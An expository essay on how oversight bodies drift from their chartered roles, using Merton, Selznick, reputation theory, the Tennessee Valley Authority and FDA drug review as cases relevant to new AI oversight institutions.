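# How AI oversight institutions drift from their chartered role over time

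## What an oversight body's mandate is, and how its work can move away from it

An oversight body is an organisation that a legislature, a government or a private founder sets up to watch over an activity on the public's behalf, such as the sale of medicines, banking or food production. Its mandate, or charter, is its founding text, which may be a statute, a minister's order or a charity's statement of purpose. Britain, the United States and the European Union now have oversight bodies for AI, and a few non-profit groups do related work. Most are a few years old, and much of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The work of older agencies has often moved away from their mandates while the texts stayed the same.

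The European Chemicals Agency, which assesses the hazards of chemicals for the EU, offers a small example. Regulators faced grave public allegations about their work on glyphosate, a common weedkiller. *Reputation and bureaucratic politics* (Rimkutė, 2022) reports that officials on the case acknowledged going beyond their legally mandated daily activities and joining a political debate to calm it. One official at the agency described writing question-and-answer sheets, filling the website with information and dealing with enormous numbers of press questions, which was "not normal for every case". Rimkutė attributes the extra work to political tension and public criticism, and her account includes no new instruction from lawmakers.

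### Chartered role, actual role, drift and ordered change

An oversight body's chartered role is what its founding text sets it up to do, while its actual role is what it does, as shown by its output, staff, budget and how others use its work. This last kind of evidence is easy to overlook. If ministers treat a research institute's report as a safety certificate, the institute has in part become a certifier, even if its researchers never intended this.

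Drift is a lasting gap between a body's chartered role and its actual role that no one with authority formally ordered. The glyphosate episode would count as drift only if the extra work continued after the dispute ended and became part of the job. Ordered change is a change of role directed by a political principal, meaning the minister, president or legislature that created the body and can change or abolish it. A statute that gives an agency a new duty is ordered change, however far the duty is from the agency's original purpose.

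Much depends on what counts as formally changing a body's role. A minister can signal a wish through a speech, the choice of a new director, or funding one team far better than another, without signing any document that changes the role. Money that a legislature votes for a named task is much closer to an order than a speech is. The charter's wording also matters. Founders often keep official goals vague, sometimes on purpose, which leaves staff free to build the programmes they believe in. Almost no activity counts as drift if the charter is vague enough, whereas even running a press office might count if the charter is very narrow.

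### Rules, values and new goals

Sociologists studied such gaps long before anyone had a theory of agency reputation, and they began with how officials behave inside the office. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) starts from the fact that a bureaucracy works only if its officials behave reliably. To secure this, it instills a stronger attachment to the rules than the work strictly needs, as a margin of safety. Promotion by seniority and the prospect of a pension strengthen the attachment. In time, officials come to value the rules for their own sake and lose sight of their purpose, a process known as goal displacement. They then adapt badly to cases the rule-makers did not foresee, so the devotion that makes the office efficient in general makes it fail in those cases.

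Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau refused him his papers because it held that the expedition had taken him out of the country. He had sailed on a ship under the American flag and lived at a base, Little America, in a region that the United States had grounds to claim. But the bureau would not treat Little America as American soil, since that would have meant taking a position on an international question outside its powers.

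This kind of displacement is hard to catch by comparing conduct with a charter, because the bureau follows every rule and still fails to serve its purpose. The public plays a small part in Merton's account, mostly as clients with a grievance who cannot go elsewhere because the office is a monopoly.

Philip Selznick distinguished an organisation, "an expendable tool" that its owners built for a job and can rebuild or scrap, from an institution, which its people have come to value for itself. *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (Besharov and Khurana, 2012) explains how an organisation takes on features of an institution. Rules are too general to settle every case, so staff use judgement. They also form habits, friendships, ranks and interest groups, while outsiders attach their own meanings to the organisation and expect it to live up to them. As a result, in Selznick's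 terms, people infuse the structure with value beyond the technical needs of the task. According to AcaWiki's summary of his 1957 book, *Leadership in administration*, his test is expendability, meaning whether members would give up the structure once it became less efficient.

An organisation acquires commitments along with values. It cannot act without allies and staff, whose needs limit what it can do next. Selznick reached this view through fieldwork on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency whose local partners gained influence over its policy. Besharov and Khurana conclude from his work that leaders often miss how a seemingly procedural choice, such as whom to work with, will affect the organisation's character. Selznick did not regard the values themselves as a defect, and he thought the leader's main task was to protect them. This is difficult because loyalty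 to the mission and loyalty to the organisation feel much the same to the people inside it.

In the sociological half of Banton and Sills's encyclopedia article *Voluntary Associations*, David Sills warns that an explicit goal in a charter does not guarantee that an organisation's procedures will serve it, because leaders want to keep their positions and informal groups set their own norms. He also cites a less gloomy observation from Peter Blau, who studied two government agencies and found that they took up new objectives once they had achieved the old ones or events had made those irrelevant. Blau called this the succession of goals. An organisation needs new goals to give its members a reason to work and to justify its existence.

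The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the case Sills studied, is one of the few organisations that have achieved what they set out to do. President Franklin Roosevelt announced it in September 1937. Its purpose, as stated in *The Dawn Of The National Foundation For Infantile Paralysis* (The President's Birthday Magazine, 1938), was to "lead, direct and unify the fight on every phase of this sickness", meaning polio. In April 1955, the Salk vaccine, which the foundation had financed, was declared safe and effective. Sills, who studied the foundation at about that time, predicted that it would adjust because its volunteers had already made it into something other than a single-purpose body. In 1967 it was still a successful charity, by then working on birth defects.

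Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, give a less tidy account. In 1951 Basil O'Connor, the foundation's president, saw that a vaccine would eventually come, and he invited an administrator named Melvin Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the future. In 1954 the polling firm Gallup asked 2,000 Americans what they knew of the foundation and which other causes they might support, while researchers from Columbia University interviewed 234 leaders of local chapters and another 1,000 members of the public. Glasser then wrote 28 criteria for a new programme. The foundation rejected old age as a cause partly because O'Connor thought the public saw it as a welfare issue, and mental illness partly because the stigma would put supporters off. In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the foundation would add arthritis, birth defects and other conditions to its work on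 polio.

Despite this care, the public did not embrace the change. Donations had begun to fall soon after the vaccine and kept falling for ten years, from a peak of more than $64 million in 1954. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent. Many chapters still thought of themselves as part of "the Polio Foundation", and more volunteers left than expected. Income rose again only in 1965, after the foundation had dropped arthritis and narrowed its work to birth defects. Sills was right that the foundation would survive, but his reason looks weaker, since many volunteers had evidently not made the change he credited them with.

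The new programme of 1958 was a planned change by the body's own leadership, so it does not count as drift either. O'Connor had the authority to change the mission and did so publicly after five years of planning. It was not quite ordered change, because no political principal stood above him. If any part of the story was drift, it was the earlier widening of the organisation by its volunteers, which nobody had decided on.

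The Townsend Organization, another association in Sills's survey, had less success with its new goals. It campaigned for national pensions during the Depression. When prosperity returned, it turned to recreation for old people and to retail sales that kept the organisation going, and its membership fell sharply. The Young Men's Christian Association, by contrast, put less emphasis on evangelism and more on athletics, and began admitting women, boys and non-Protestants. Sills thought such case histories were too fragmentary to show when an organisation will adapt.

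### Reputation and its audiences

O'Connor blamed the fall in income on an "image problem", by which he meant that the public associated the March of Dimes, the foundation's fundraising campaign, so closely with polio that donations fell as the disease declined. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has built a theory of public agencies around such images, basing much of it on research into how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by a network of audiences.

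An audience is any group whose opinion the body depends on, such as legislators, journalists, scientists, campaigners, the companies it supervises and its own staff. Older theories of regulation tend to focus on one audience. Principal-agent theory concentrates on the politicians who gave the agency its powers, and capture theory on the industry it regulates. Carpenter advises anyone who wants to explain a regulator's conduct to "look at the audience, and look at the threats" (quoted in Maor, 2016, *Missing Areas in the Bureaucratic Reputation Framework*). A reputational threat is public criticism, or an event, that could lower an audience's opinion of the body. Maor adds that audiences seldom see an agency's work directly, and that they infer, assume or feel much of what they believe about it. A body can therefore do its job well and still have a poor reputation, or the reverse.

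Reputation in this theory has four dimensions, and Rimkutė describes each by what an audience looks for:

- Performance: whether the body achieves its aims, and whether it acts with enough vigour to make others comply.
- Morality: whether it protects people, shows compassion to those whom its decisions hurt, and behaves openly and honestly.
- Technical skill: whether its evidence, methods and staff meet professional standards.
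- Correct procedure: whether it reached its decision by a fair and lawful process, whatever the decision was.

Different audiences give these different weights, so pleasing one can alienate another. During the glyphosate dispute Bernhard Url, director of the European Food Safety Authority, which gives the EU scientific advice on food risks, described hostile claims as part of "an orchestrated campaign" and defended the scientific process set out in law. He wrote in 2018 that representing people's values was the job of politicians, not of bodies like his. A scientist, or a manufacturer who wants predictable rules, would probably find that reassuring, but a campaigner who believes a food agency should lean towards caution would take it as a refusal to listen. If the agency had stretched its findings to satisfy the campaigner, it would have risked its standing with scientists.

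Bodies with the power to compel others seem to attract the most criticism. *How does organizational task matter for the reputation of public agencies?* (Verhoest, Boon and colleagues, 2021) examined ten years of media coverage of 40 agencies in Denmark and Flanders. Regulators attracted more reputational threats than other agencies on all four dimensions, and bodies that hand out or collect money came between regulators and agencies that deliver services. This fits the expectation that regulators provoke anger because they limit what others may do. There was an equally good reason to expect service agencies to be criticized most, since the public can see their failures and knows whom to blame. The data cover only criticism in the media, not what ministers or company chiefs say in private.

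Drift can begin when an audience comes to expect something that the charter does not include. If the body fails to provide it, critics complain, and staff take on the new activity to protect the body's reputation, even though no one has ordered them to. The activity then continues because dropping it would disappoint people who now rely on it. Maor, drawing on Selznick and the political scientist James Q. Wilson, argues that the formative years matter most because that is when leaders choose which allies and clients to direct the work towards. If so, the AI bodies are now at the stage when audiences influence them most.

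Concern for reputation can also keep a body within its mandate. An agency's reputation rests partly on a claim to do something that no other body does, and Url answered his critics by refusing to take on a wider role. The theory can therefore explain both drift and its absence. With many audiences and four dimensions of reputation to choose from, one can describe almost any conduct afterwards as an attempt to protect reputation. Rimkutė concedes that researchers still know little about which dimensions agencies put first, or how a threat alters their choices. A reputational explanation is convincing only if it specifies the audience and the threat, and if the threat came before the change.

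### Other meanings of drift in political science

Political scientists use "drift" in several narrower senses. One is bureaucratic drift, in which an agency departs from what its legislators wanted. Lawmakers delegate because officials know more than they do, and the officials then use their discretion to make a different policy. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of rule-making by American federal agencies, traces the idea to articles that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast published in 1987 and 1989, and cites Shepsle's use of the phrase in 1992.

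Coalitional drift originates with politicians. One majority strikes a bargain and creates an agency to carry it out, then an election brings in a new majority that dislikes the bargain and steers the agency away from it. If the new majority does this by statute, it is ordered change, but if it uses hostile hearings and hints about next year's budget, the case is harder to classify. Remedies for coalitional drift conflict with remedies for drift by officials, because a legislature that shields an agency from its own successors also gives the agency's officials more freedom to pursue their own aims.

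Policy drift can occur without anyone acting, because a rule's effects change when the world around it changes and the rule does not. Galvin and Hacker trace this through American labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, and argue that the disruption creates new interests and alliances, which then shape later reform. A law that covered only AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation would drift if developers learned to build equally capable models with less. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) compares drift with conversion, in which the text also stays the same but the people who apply it turn it to new uses, often by reinterpreting an ambiguous rule.

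A lasting gap between chartered and actual role that no one ordered overlaps most with the concepts of bureaucratic drift and conversion. It is broader than bureaucratic drift in one respect, because no one in the legislature has to object to it. Lawmakers may be pleased with what the body has become, and may even have called for the change in speeches, without ever changing its mandate.

### Five questions to ask of any case

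Telling these things apart in practice takes evidence of several kinds, and five questions bring most of it out.

1. What did the founding text set the body up to do? The version that counts is the one in force at the start, together with anything it ruled out.
2. What did the body later do, and what is the evidence? Budgets, staff posts and published work are better guides than speeches about them.
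3. Which audience wanted the change? There should be some sign that it asked before the body moved.
4. Did anyone with authority order it? A statute, an executive order or a minister's letter of instruction would settle the matter.
5. Which rival explanation fits? The usual candidates are new orders, more or less money, and a change in the technology or the problem.

The last question may have more than one right answer, because the cause of a change can differ from the cause of its direction. The vaccine explains why the polio foundation needed a new purpose in the late 1950s. Explaining why it chose birth defects over old age requires looking at its skills in virus research and childhood disease, and at what its leaders believed donors and volunteers would accept, which they had worked to find out.

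A change of name is weak evidence under the second question. The foundation became the National Foundation in 1958, when it also broadened its programme. It narrowed its work to birth defects in the mid-1960s, but became the March of Dimes Birth Defects Foundation only in 1976, according to Baghdady and Maddock's text, or 1979, according to their timeline. Dating that change of work by the change of name would give an error of more than a decade. It is just as easy to infer a change of work where there was none, since a new minister can quickly rename an office and leave its staff and their work unchanged.

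Drift also doesn't prove that a body has failed. Sills points out that new goals may be better than the ones they replace. The political scientists Callander and Krehbiel make a more formal argument in the same direction, and their theory appears in an abstract for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy*. The effects of a fixed statute change with circumstances, and a legislature that needs large majorities to act will be slow to correct them. An agency with some autonomy can make the adjustment instead. On this view, a body that never departed from its original instructions would serve its founders less well over time.

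That argument assumes that the agency uses its freedom to keep policy in line with changing conditions, but an agency with a strong reputation may use it for other purposes. Rimkutė cites Bertelli and Busuioc's warning that such agencies can limit what their legitimate political principals can do, deflect oversight and, for a time, hide their own regulatory failures. Whether a useful departure from the charter is acceptable therefore depends a good deal on whether the principal knew about it and could still have stopped it.

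## The Tennessee Valley Authority: local partners change a federal programme

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a corporation owned by the US government. Congress created it in 1933 to develop the Tennessee River basin, which covers parts of seven southern states and was then very poor. The TVA builds dams and sells electricity. It is not an oversight body, since it has never had the job of supervising an industry. Its history is relevant to oversight bodies because Philip Selznick developed the idea of co-optation there, and because its conduct over nine decades can be compared with its charter.

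### The 1933 Act and the first three directors

The Act's long title, reproduced in DocsTeach's *Tennessee Valley Authority Act* (1933), lists navigation, flood control, reforestation, the proper use of marginal land, agricultural and industrial development, and national defence. The last item referred to Muscle Shoals in Alabama, where the government owned a nitrate plant and a hydroelectric dam from the First World War. The title does not mention electricity, but a later clause, quoted in Milestone Documents' *Tennessee Valley Authority Act* (1933), empowers the board to "sell the surplus power not used in its operations". In 1935 Congress added that the board should run its dams primarily for navigation and flood control, and generate power as far as those purposes allowed.

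The charter was very loose. It made the Authority responsible for a whole region and left the board to decide what that meant (Welton, Phillips and Luke 2025, *Not Just Another Utility*). The paper quotes Steven Neuse, a biographer of one of the directors: "no one knew exactly what the president wanted from TVA".

President Roosevelt appointed three directors. The chairman, Arthur Morgan, was a flood-control engineer and college president. His biography, *FDR's Utopian*, describes his dream of building a community around education and a strict moral code. According to Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Tennessee Valley Authority*, he wanted private companies to distribute the Authority's electricity so that it could focus on regional planning, reforestation, handicrafts and self-help cooperatives with their own currency. Harcourt Morgan, no relation, was an entomologist and president of the University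 of Tennessee. David Lilienthal was a utilities lawyer who distrusted the private companies, which had electrified only 3 per cent of the valley's farms by 1933. He wanted the Authority to distribute its own power.

Within months the three directors had divided the work. Arthur Morgan took the dams and most of the planning, Harcourt Morgan took farming and fertiliser, and Lilienthal took electric power and legal affairs. Each could run his area much as he liked, so one director's convictions could become the Authority's policy.

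### How the land-grant colleges came to run the farm programme

Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is mainly about Harcourt Morgan's share of the work. Selznick did most of the research in 1942 and 1943, when he spent time inside the agency, read its files, and interviewed its staff and outsiders who dealt with it. He had trained at Columbia University under Robert Merton, whose account of goal displacement also centred on the unplanned results of official action. According to Betz's *Philip Selznick* (1964), Selznick's interest in the informal groups that alter or undermine formal policy came from Merton.

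He begins with the Authority's weakness. It was a newcomer from Washington, the private utilities were hostile, and its reservoirs were going to flood farmland. It needed help from people farmers already trusted, and the land-grant colleges employed such people. These colleges are state institutions that Congress endowed with public land in the nineteenth century to teach agriculture and other practical subjects. Their extension services employ county agents, who advise farmers in person. Harcourt Morgan had spent much of his career in the land-grant system.

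The Act let the board cooperate with experiment stations, demonstration farms and farmers' associations in introducing new fertilisers. In 1934 the Authority, the Department of Agriculture and the colleges of the seven states signed an agreement. The colleges' extension services would run the farm programme in the field, and the Authority would supply fertiliser and pay for extra staff. The programme worked mainly through demonstration farms. According to *Scientists of the Soil*, the Authority's own account, farmers received free fertiliser and advice from about 200 experts, and in return had to show their neighbours their methods and results.

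Selznick found that the colleges' influence went well beyond fieldwork. Many of the Authority's agricultural staff came from the extension services and acted as the colleges' representatives inside the agency. The county agents worked closely with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the main organisation of established commercial farmers. The Authority's fertiliser and money therefore strengthened the Farm Bureau's side in the farm politics of the 1930s, and its agricultural staff took up that side's disputes.

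One of these was with the Soil Conservation Service, a federal agency that wanted farmers to form conservation districts so that it could deal with them without going through the colleges. The Authority did not encourage the districts, and they spread more slowly in the valley than in much of the country. It had its own reason to prefer its demonstration farms, since many farmers were too poor for soil conservation to last unless their incomes also rose. Another quarrel was with the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to tenants and poor farmers and which the Farm Bureau wanted to abolish. Selznick found that the Authority's agricultural staff sided with the Farm Bureau, although the Authority was itself a creation of the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic recovery and reform.

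Poorer farmers benefited less from the programme. Demonstration farms suited owners with land to spare, which sharecroppers did not have. The success story in *Scientists of the Soil* is a Dutch-born engineer with 250 acres, though one example is weak evidence. The Authority partnered with the white colleges, and the separate black colleges had no comparable role. Welton and colleagues also cite the historian Melissa Walker, who found that black households facing removal from reservoir land were rarely referred to the extension service or to federal resettlement programmes.

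Selznick gave most weight to the effect on the land around the reservoirs. At first the Authority bought a wide strip beyond the waterline, and its foresters planted part of it to protect the reservoir. The agricultural staff opposed public ownership on this scale because it took land out of farming, and in time they persuaded the Authority to buy much less, over the objections of its own foresters and planners. The charter called for reforestation and the proper use of land, so a partner's views had limited the Authority's work on its stated purposes.

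### Formal and informal co-optation

Selznick, quoted by Betz, defined co-optation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy-determining structure" of an organisation to avert threats to its stability or existence. The dictionary entry *co-optation* lists high status, specialist knowledge and the ability to do damage as reasons an organisation may absorb outsiders.

In formal co-optation, an organisation publicly gives outsiders an official role, such as a seat on a committee, and a share of the responsibility, but keeps most of the power. Selznick's examples were the voluntary associations through which farmers helped to administer the fertiliser programme and distribute electricity. Members held meetings and did much of the routine work, but the county agents and the Authority decided policy.

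In informal co-optation, the organisation instead yields real influence to a group strong enough to threaten it. It does not acknowledge this, because a public agency that admits to following one interest loses its claim to act for everyone. The colleges had no seat on the board as institutions, and no document gave them a veto over land purchases. Comparing the Authority's organisation chart with its charter would not have revealed their influence. Selznick found it by following particular decisions through the files and asking who had wanted what.

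The Authority called its way of working "grass roots" democracy. According to this doctrine, a federal agency should be based in the region it serves, make its own decisions there, and work through the people's existing institutions. Selznick thought the doctrine protected the agency, because its leaders could use it to reassure the valley that they were partners and not intruders, and to argue in Washington that no cabinet department should absorb the agency. But the Authority could not easily go around local institutions when it disagreed with them, because it had promised to work through them. In farming, "the people" came to mean the groups that had already organised.

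Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* reaches a similar view of Lilienthal's own book, *Democracy on the March* (1944), calling it propaganda that kept Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, from taking control of the Authority. The essay portrays the real TVA as a centralised bureaucracy that gave even its construction labourers aptitude tests and built almost everything with its own staff. This helps show where Selznick's finding applies, since the Authority shared out its work on farming, parks and libraries but kept the dams under its direct control.

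Fear for the agency's survival only partly explains the farm agreement. Harcourt Morgan believed in the colleges before he joined the board and would probably have turned to them even if the Authority had been popular. The Authority's need for allies better explains why the other directors let him do it and why nobody took the programme back from the colleges.

### From regional planning to electric power

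Arthur Morgan, the chairman, lost the argument about what the Authority was for. Harcourt Morgan usually voted with Lilienthal, and the outvoted chairman began to attack his colleagues in public. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* dates the climax of the dispute to 1938, when Roosevelt's political fortunes were at their lowest. That March the president called the directors to the White House, and when Arthur Morgan would not substantiate his charges, Roosevelt dismissed him. Lilienthal became chairman in 1941 and focused the agency on its dams.

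*Prisoners of Myth* (Hargrove, 1994) builds on Selznick's book and follows the Authority's leaders over six decades. According to this history, on which Welton and colleagues rely heavily, Lilienthal set out to increase the region's use of electricity as well as its supply. Demand then outgrew what the river could supply. The Authority burned no coal in the 1930s, 1.2 million tons in 1951 and 12 million tons in 1955. By 1970 almost 80 per cent of its power came from coal, and it had begun a nuclear programme. This expansion is hard to describe as selling surplus power from dams built for navigation.

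Wartime demand explains the scale of the Authority's power business better than it explains why the board put power first, because the board had already made that choice by 1938, before the war began. The Authority finished the huge Douglas Dam in little more than a year, in 1943, and it powered war factories and the laboratory at Oak Ridge that worked on the atomic bomb. In the 1950s federal nuclear plants took as much as half of its output.

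Electricity brought in revenue and regional planning did not, which gave power an advantage in any contest over budgets. But the large financial changes also came too late to explain the Authority's original shift towards power. In the 1950s Congress, under pressure from private utilities, refused to pay for further expansion. In 1959 it agreed to let the Authority borrow by selling bonds, on condition that it stayed within its existing territory. Appropriations for everything other than power ended in 1998, and the Authority has since had to pay for flood control and reservoir care from electricity sales and user fees. These decisions made power the permanent centre of the organisation, at least two decades after Lilienthal had put it there.

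Concern for reputation poorly explains the original choice. A board that mainly wanted to avoid criticism would have followed Arthur Morgan and let the private companies distribute the power. Lilienthal's course made enemies of those companies, which challenged the Authority in the Supreme Court. The Court upheld it in 1936 and 1939, as Sarah Pruitt recounts. President Eisenhower called the Authority "creeping socialism", and in 1955 a federal task force recommended decommissioning it. Its power business brought on these threats, and the Authority responded by looking for its own source of money so it could keep growing.

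Reputation explains much better why the Authority could not change direction later. David Freeman, whom President Carter appointed chairman in the late 1970s, wanted to make the Authority an "energy laboratory" for conservation, solar power and electric vehicles. "We are not just another utility," he told staff. But the local companies that distributed its power, and their customers, had come to expect cheap electricity and little else. Bills were rising largely because of the overgrown nuclear programme, but Hargrove shows that the distributors attacked Freeman and his conservation schemes. He cancelled several nuclear plants but never won much support for the laboratory.

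By then, according to American Heritage's *TVA It Ain't What It Used to Be*, national politicians and consumer groups were rediscovering the Authority as a model for reforming private utilities, while farmers, ratepayers and coal suppliers in its own region were in revolt against it.

### What critics have left of Selznick's account

In *Power Plays*, the sociologist Richard Colignon (1997) re-examines the same history using a conflict model, in which struggles among New Deal factions, policy networks and men who meant to dominate shaped the Authority. Selznick tended to describe the organisation as having needs, such as stability, which it met through co-optation. A conflict reading explains events by what individuals wanted, not by what the Authority needed. Harcourt Morgan wanted the colleges in charge, Lilienthal wanted public power, and their alliance against the chairman gave each of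 them what he wanted. This reading fits the voting on the board and explains why the farm concession and the turn to public power happened under the same two men.

Betz reported in 1964 that many critics had faulted Selznick for treating organisations as if they were living things. Betz thought this was a real problem only where it led to badly framed questions. It did so here to some extent, because asking what the Authority needed draws attention away from who within it gained. Alvin Gouldner had objected in 1955 that Selznick dwelt on the pressures that defeat democratic aims and neglected those that help them.

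The colleges naturally viewed the partnership more favourably. In an appraisal of their work with the Authority, Carleton Ball wrote of "mutual advantages in Federal-State cooperation". The Authority did benefit, because without the county agents it would have had to build its own field service among farmers who had no particular reason to listen to it. Selznick argued that the partnership altered the Authority's policies, but he did not deny that it worked. Neither the rivalries Colignon described nor the colleges' satisfaction contradicts his argument.

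A close study of one case, like Selznick's, can show that a process occurs and how one step leads to the next, but not how common the process is or what the Authority would have done with other partners. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* tested part of his idea on performance data from 500 organisations over five years. It found that outside partners can bias an organisation's work towards its better-off clients, much as the Farm Bureau's allies did in the valley. This supports Selznick's account of who benefits, but does not test his claim that agencies give way in order to survive.

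### The five questions

| Question | Farm programme | Electric power |
|---|---|---|
| What did the founding text set the body up to do? | Develop agriculture, replant forests and put poor land to proper use | Sell surplus power and supply farms and villages that lacked it |
| What did it later do? | Favoured the colleges and their allies over rival farm agencies, and bought less reservoir land | Became a large utility that ran mostly on coal by 1970 |
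| Which audience wanted the change? | The colleges, the extension services and the Farm Bureau | Supporters of public power, and later the distributors and their customers |
| Did anyone with authority order it? | The board agreed to the partnership, but no president or Congress ordered its effects on policy | In part: Roosevelt removed the main opponent, and Congress let the Authority borrow to expand |
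| Which rival explanation fits? | Harcourt Morgan's own convictions | Lilienthal's convictions at the start, then demand and money |

The farm programme is a better example of drift than the turn to electric power. The Act allowed the Authority to work with farm bodies, but nobody above the board told it to take their side against other federal agencies or to give up public land. The need for local support explains these actions at least as well as any order or budget does, although Harcourt Morgan's background makes it impossible to separate the two causes cleanly. The turn to electric power began with a director's reading of a vague charter, which a sympathetic president supported. By 1959 Congress had made so much of it official that most of what followed was ordered change.

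## The US Food and Drug Administration: press and patient pressure on drug review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and its charter for this work is much tighter than the TVA's. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company needs the agency's approval before it can market a new drug. Since 1962 the company has also had to show that the drug works. Congress left officials much more freedom over how long to take over a decision. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that an agency can shape policy by waiting to decide. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA's critics complained more about how slowly it approved drugs than about which drugs it rejected.

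### Two errors, only one of them easy to see

A drug regulator can approve a drug that is unsafe or does not work (a Type I error), or reject one that would have helped (a Type II error). *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026), a review of 15 studies of the agency, uses these statistical terms. A long delay is a milder form of the Type II error, since patients go without a useful drug during the review.

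A reporter can identify the victims of a bad approval and trace their injuries to the drug and then to the officials who approved it. The victims of a delay are much harder to find. If a patient dies in March and the agency approves a treatment for the disease in June, most people will blame the disease. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, tried to draw attention to such deaths in *Deadly Overcaution*. Whenever the agency announces a drug that will save lives, the institute asks how many people died waiting for it.

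After thalidomide, officials feared bad approvals far more than delays. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere prescribed the drug from the late 1950s as a sedative and for morning sickness, and thousands of women who took it gave birth to babies with missing or malformed limbs. In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it because she found the manufacturer's safety evidence inadequate. When newspapers reported the story in 1962, she became a national heroine. President Kennedy gave her a medal, and within months Congress passed the amendments that required proof of effectiveness.

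The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, notes the irony that the new law addressed effectiveness when thalidomide's problem was safety. It also quotes a commentary saying that Kelsey's colleagues learned from her honours that "there is no credit to be gained for lives saved" by acting quickly.

The refusal did earn the agency credit. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) reports that observers of the 1962 law think the refusal was crucial in Congress granting the agency wider discretion. A reputation for protecting consumers wins an agency public support, helps it withstand political attacks, and makes it easier to recruit and keep good staff. One harmful approval could put these benefits at risk.

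### How patients made delay visible

Complaints about delay began well before AIDS. In the 1970s drug companies and sympathetic economists argued that a "drug lag" kept Americans waiting for medicines already on sale in Europe. Davis and Abraham (2013) write in *The Political Economy of 'Innovative' Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era* that one early response came in 1974, when the agency began grading applications A, B or C by likely benefit so that staff could deal with the most important ones sooner.

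AIDS patients, who had no approved treatment until 1987, became the public face of the complaint. They and their friends organised, and in October 1988 activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters and accused it of "blocking the delivery of promising therapies to people with AIDS". Davis and Abraham quote one official who described the activists' lesson as "you can protect people to death", and another who later recalled that until the mid-1980s Congress and the public had wanted the agency to take its time and be certain.

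Companies normally test a drug in three phases: a small safety study, a mid-sized trial in patients, and large trials to confirm the result. In 1987 and 1988 the FDA relaxed this sequence for some drugs.

- It approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, after a review of three and a half months. The evidence for its effectiveness came from one phase II trial, in which 281 patients took the drug or a placebo for six months. Even before approval, the agency and the manufacturer had supplied AZT to more than 4,800 patients.
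- Its "treatment IND" rules of 1987 (IND stands for investigational new drug) let companies supply experimental drugs to people with serious or life-threatening diseases who had no satisfactory alternative and could not join a trial.
- It allowed Americans to import small quantities of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use.
- Its "Subpart E" rules of 1988 allowed approval after phase II for drugs against life-threatening or severely debilitating diseases.

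The activists' 1988 demonstration cannot have caused the approval of AZT or the treatment IND rules, because both came more than a year earlier. At the time of the protest, no company had a new AIDS drug awaiting a decision. Davis and Abraham attribute the treatment IND rules mainly to the epidemic and, to a lesser extent, to patients' demands. The officials' memories are better evidence of how the protest changed their view of their job than of what caused each new rule.

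### Approval as a decision about when to stop waiting

Carpenter models drug review as an optimal stopping problem, a choice about when to stop collecting information and act. The regulator can approve a drug at any time as evidence about its dangers accumulates. Reversing an approval hurts the regulator because it exposes the earlier mistake.

Let μ be the drug's true danger, meaning the rate at which it harms patients. The agency cannot see μ directly. It sees the harm observed in trials up to time t, which is

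X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where z(t) is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of t, and σ sets how strong the noise is. Suppose the agency starts with a normally distributed estimate of μ whose variance is s. By the standard rule for updating such an estimate, the variance after t months is 1/(1/s + t/σ²). It falls quickly at first and then slowly, so each extra month of review teaches the agency less than the month before.

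In Carpenter's model, the agency approves a drug only when the benefit of approval exceeds both the likely damage to its reputation and the value of what it could still learn. It therefore waits longer than a regulator who simply weighed benefits against harms and would approve the drug as soon as it looked safe enough. Pressure from patients and companies pushes the agency to approve sooner by making each month of delay more damaging to it.

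Suppose, as an invented example, that three more months of review would cut the chance of a bad approval from 10 to 6 per cent, and that a bad approval would lose the agency 100 units of reputation. Waiting would then reduce its expected loss by 4 units, from 10 to 6. If the agency loses 1 unit a month to public pressure, it loses only 3 by waiting, so it waits. At 2 units a month it would lose 6, so it approves the drug without the extra review. The loss from pressure equals the benefit of waiting at one and a third units a month.

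The same invented figures can show the effects of a disaster like thalidomide and of a late stage of review. If the memory of a disaster doubles the agency's loss from a bad approval to 200 units, waiting saves 8 units, and the agency waits even under the heavier pressure. If the loss is again 100 units, but a further three months would only cut the chance of error from 6 to 4 per cent, waiting would save 2 units and lose at least 3, so the agency stops. In this simplified sum, patients' health affects the decision only through pressure on their behalf. A drug for a disease with no organised patients would therefore wait longer than an equally good drug for a disease in the news.

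In Carpenter's full model, companies that submit many drugs can expect quicker approvals, even if their safety record is below average, because the agency is less uncertain about them. The model also predicts quicker approval for the first drugs for a disease than for later ones, even when the later ones are better, because the first ones do more to satisfy organised patients.

Both patterns favour large, established companies, although no company in the model has political influence. Economists who follow George Stigler often treat such an advantage as a sign that the industry has captured its regulator. Carpenter shows that an agency that answers to consumers could produce the same advantage. This weakens much of the evidence for capture, but it also makes large companies' quicker approvals poor evidence for his own theory, since both theories predict them.

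### Patient groups and the press in the data

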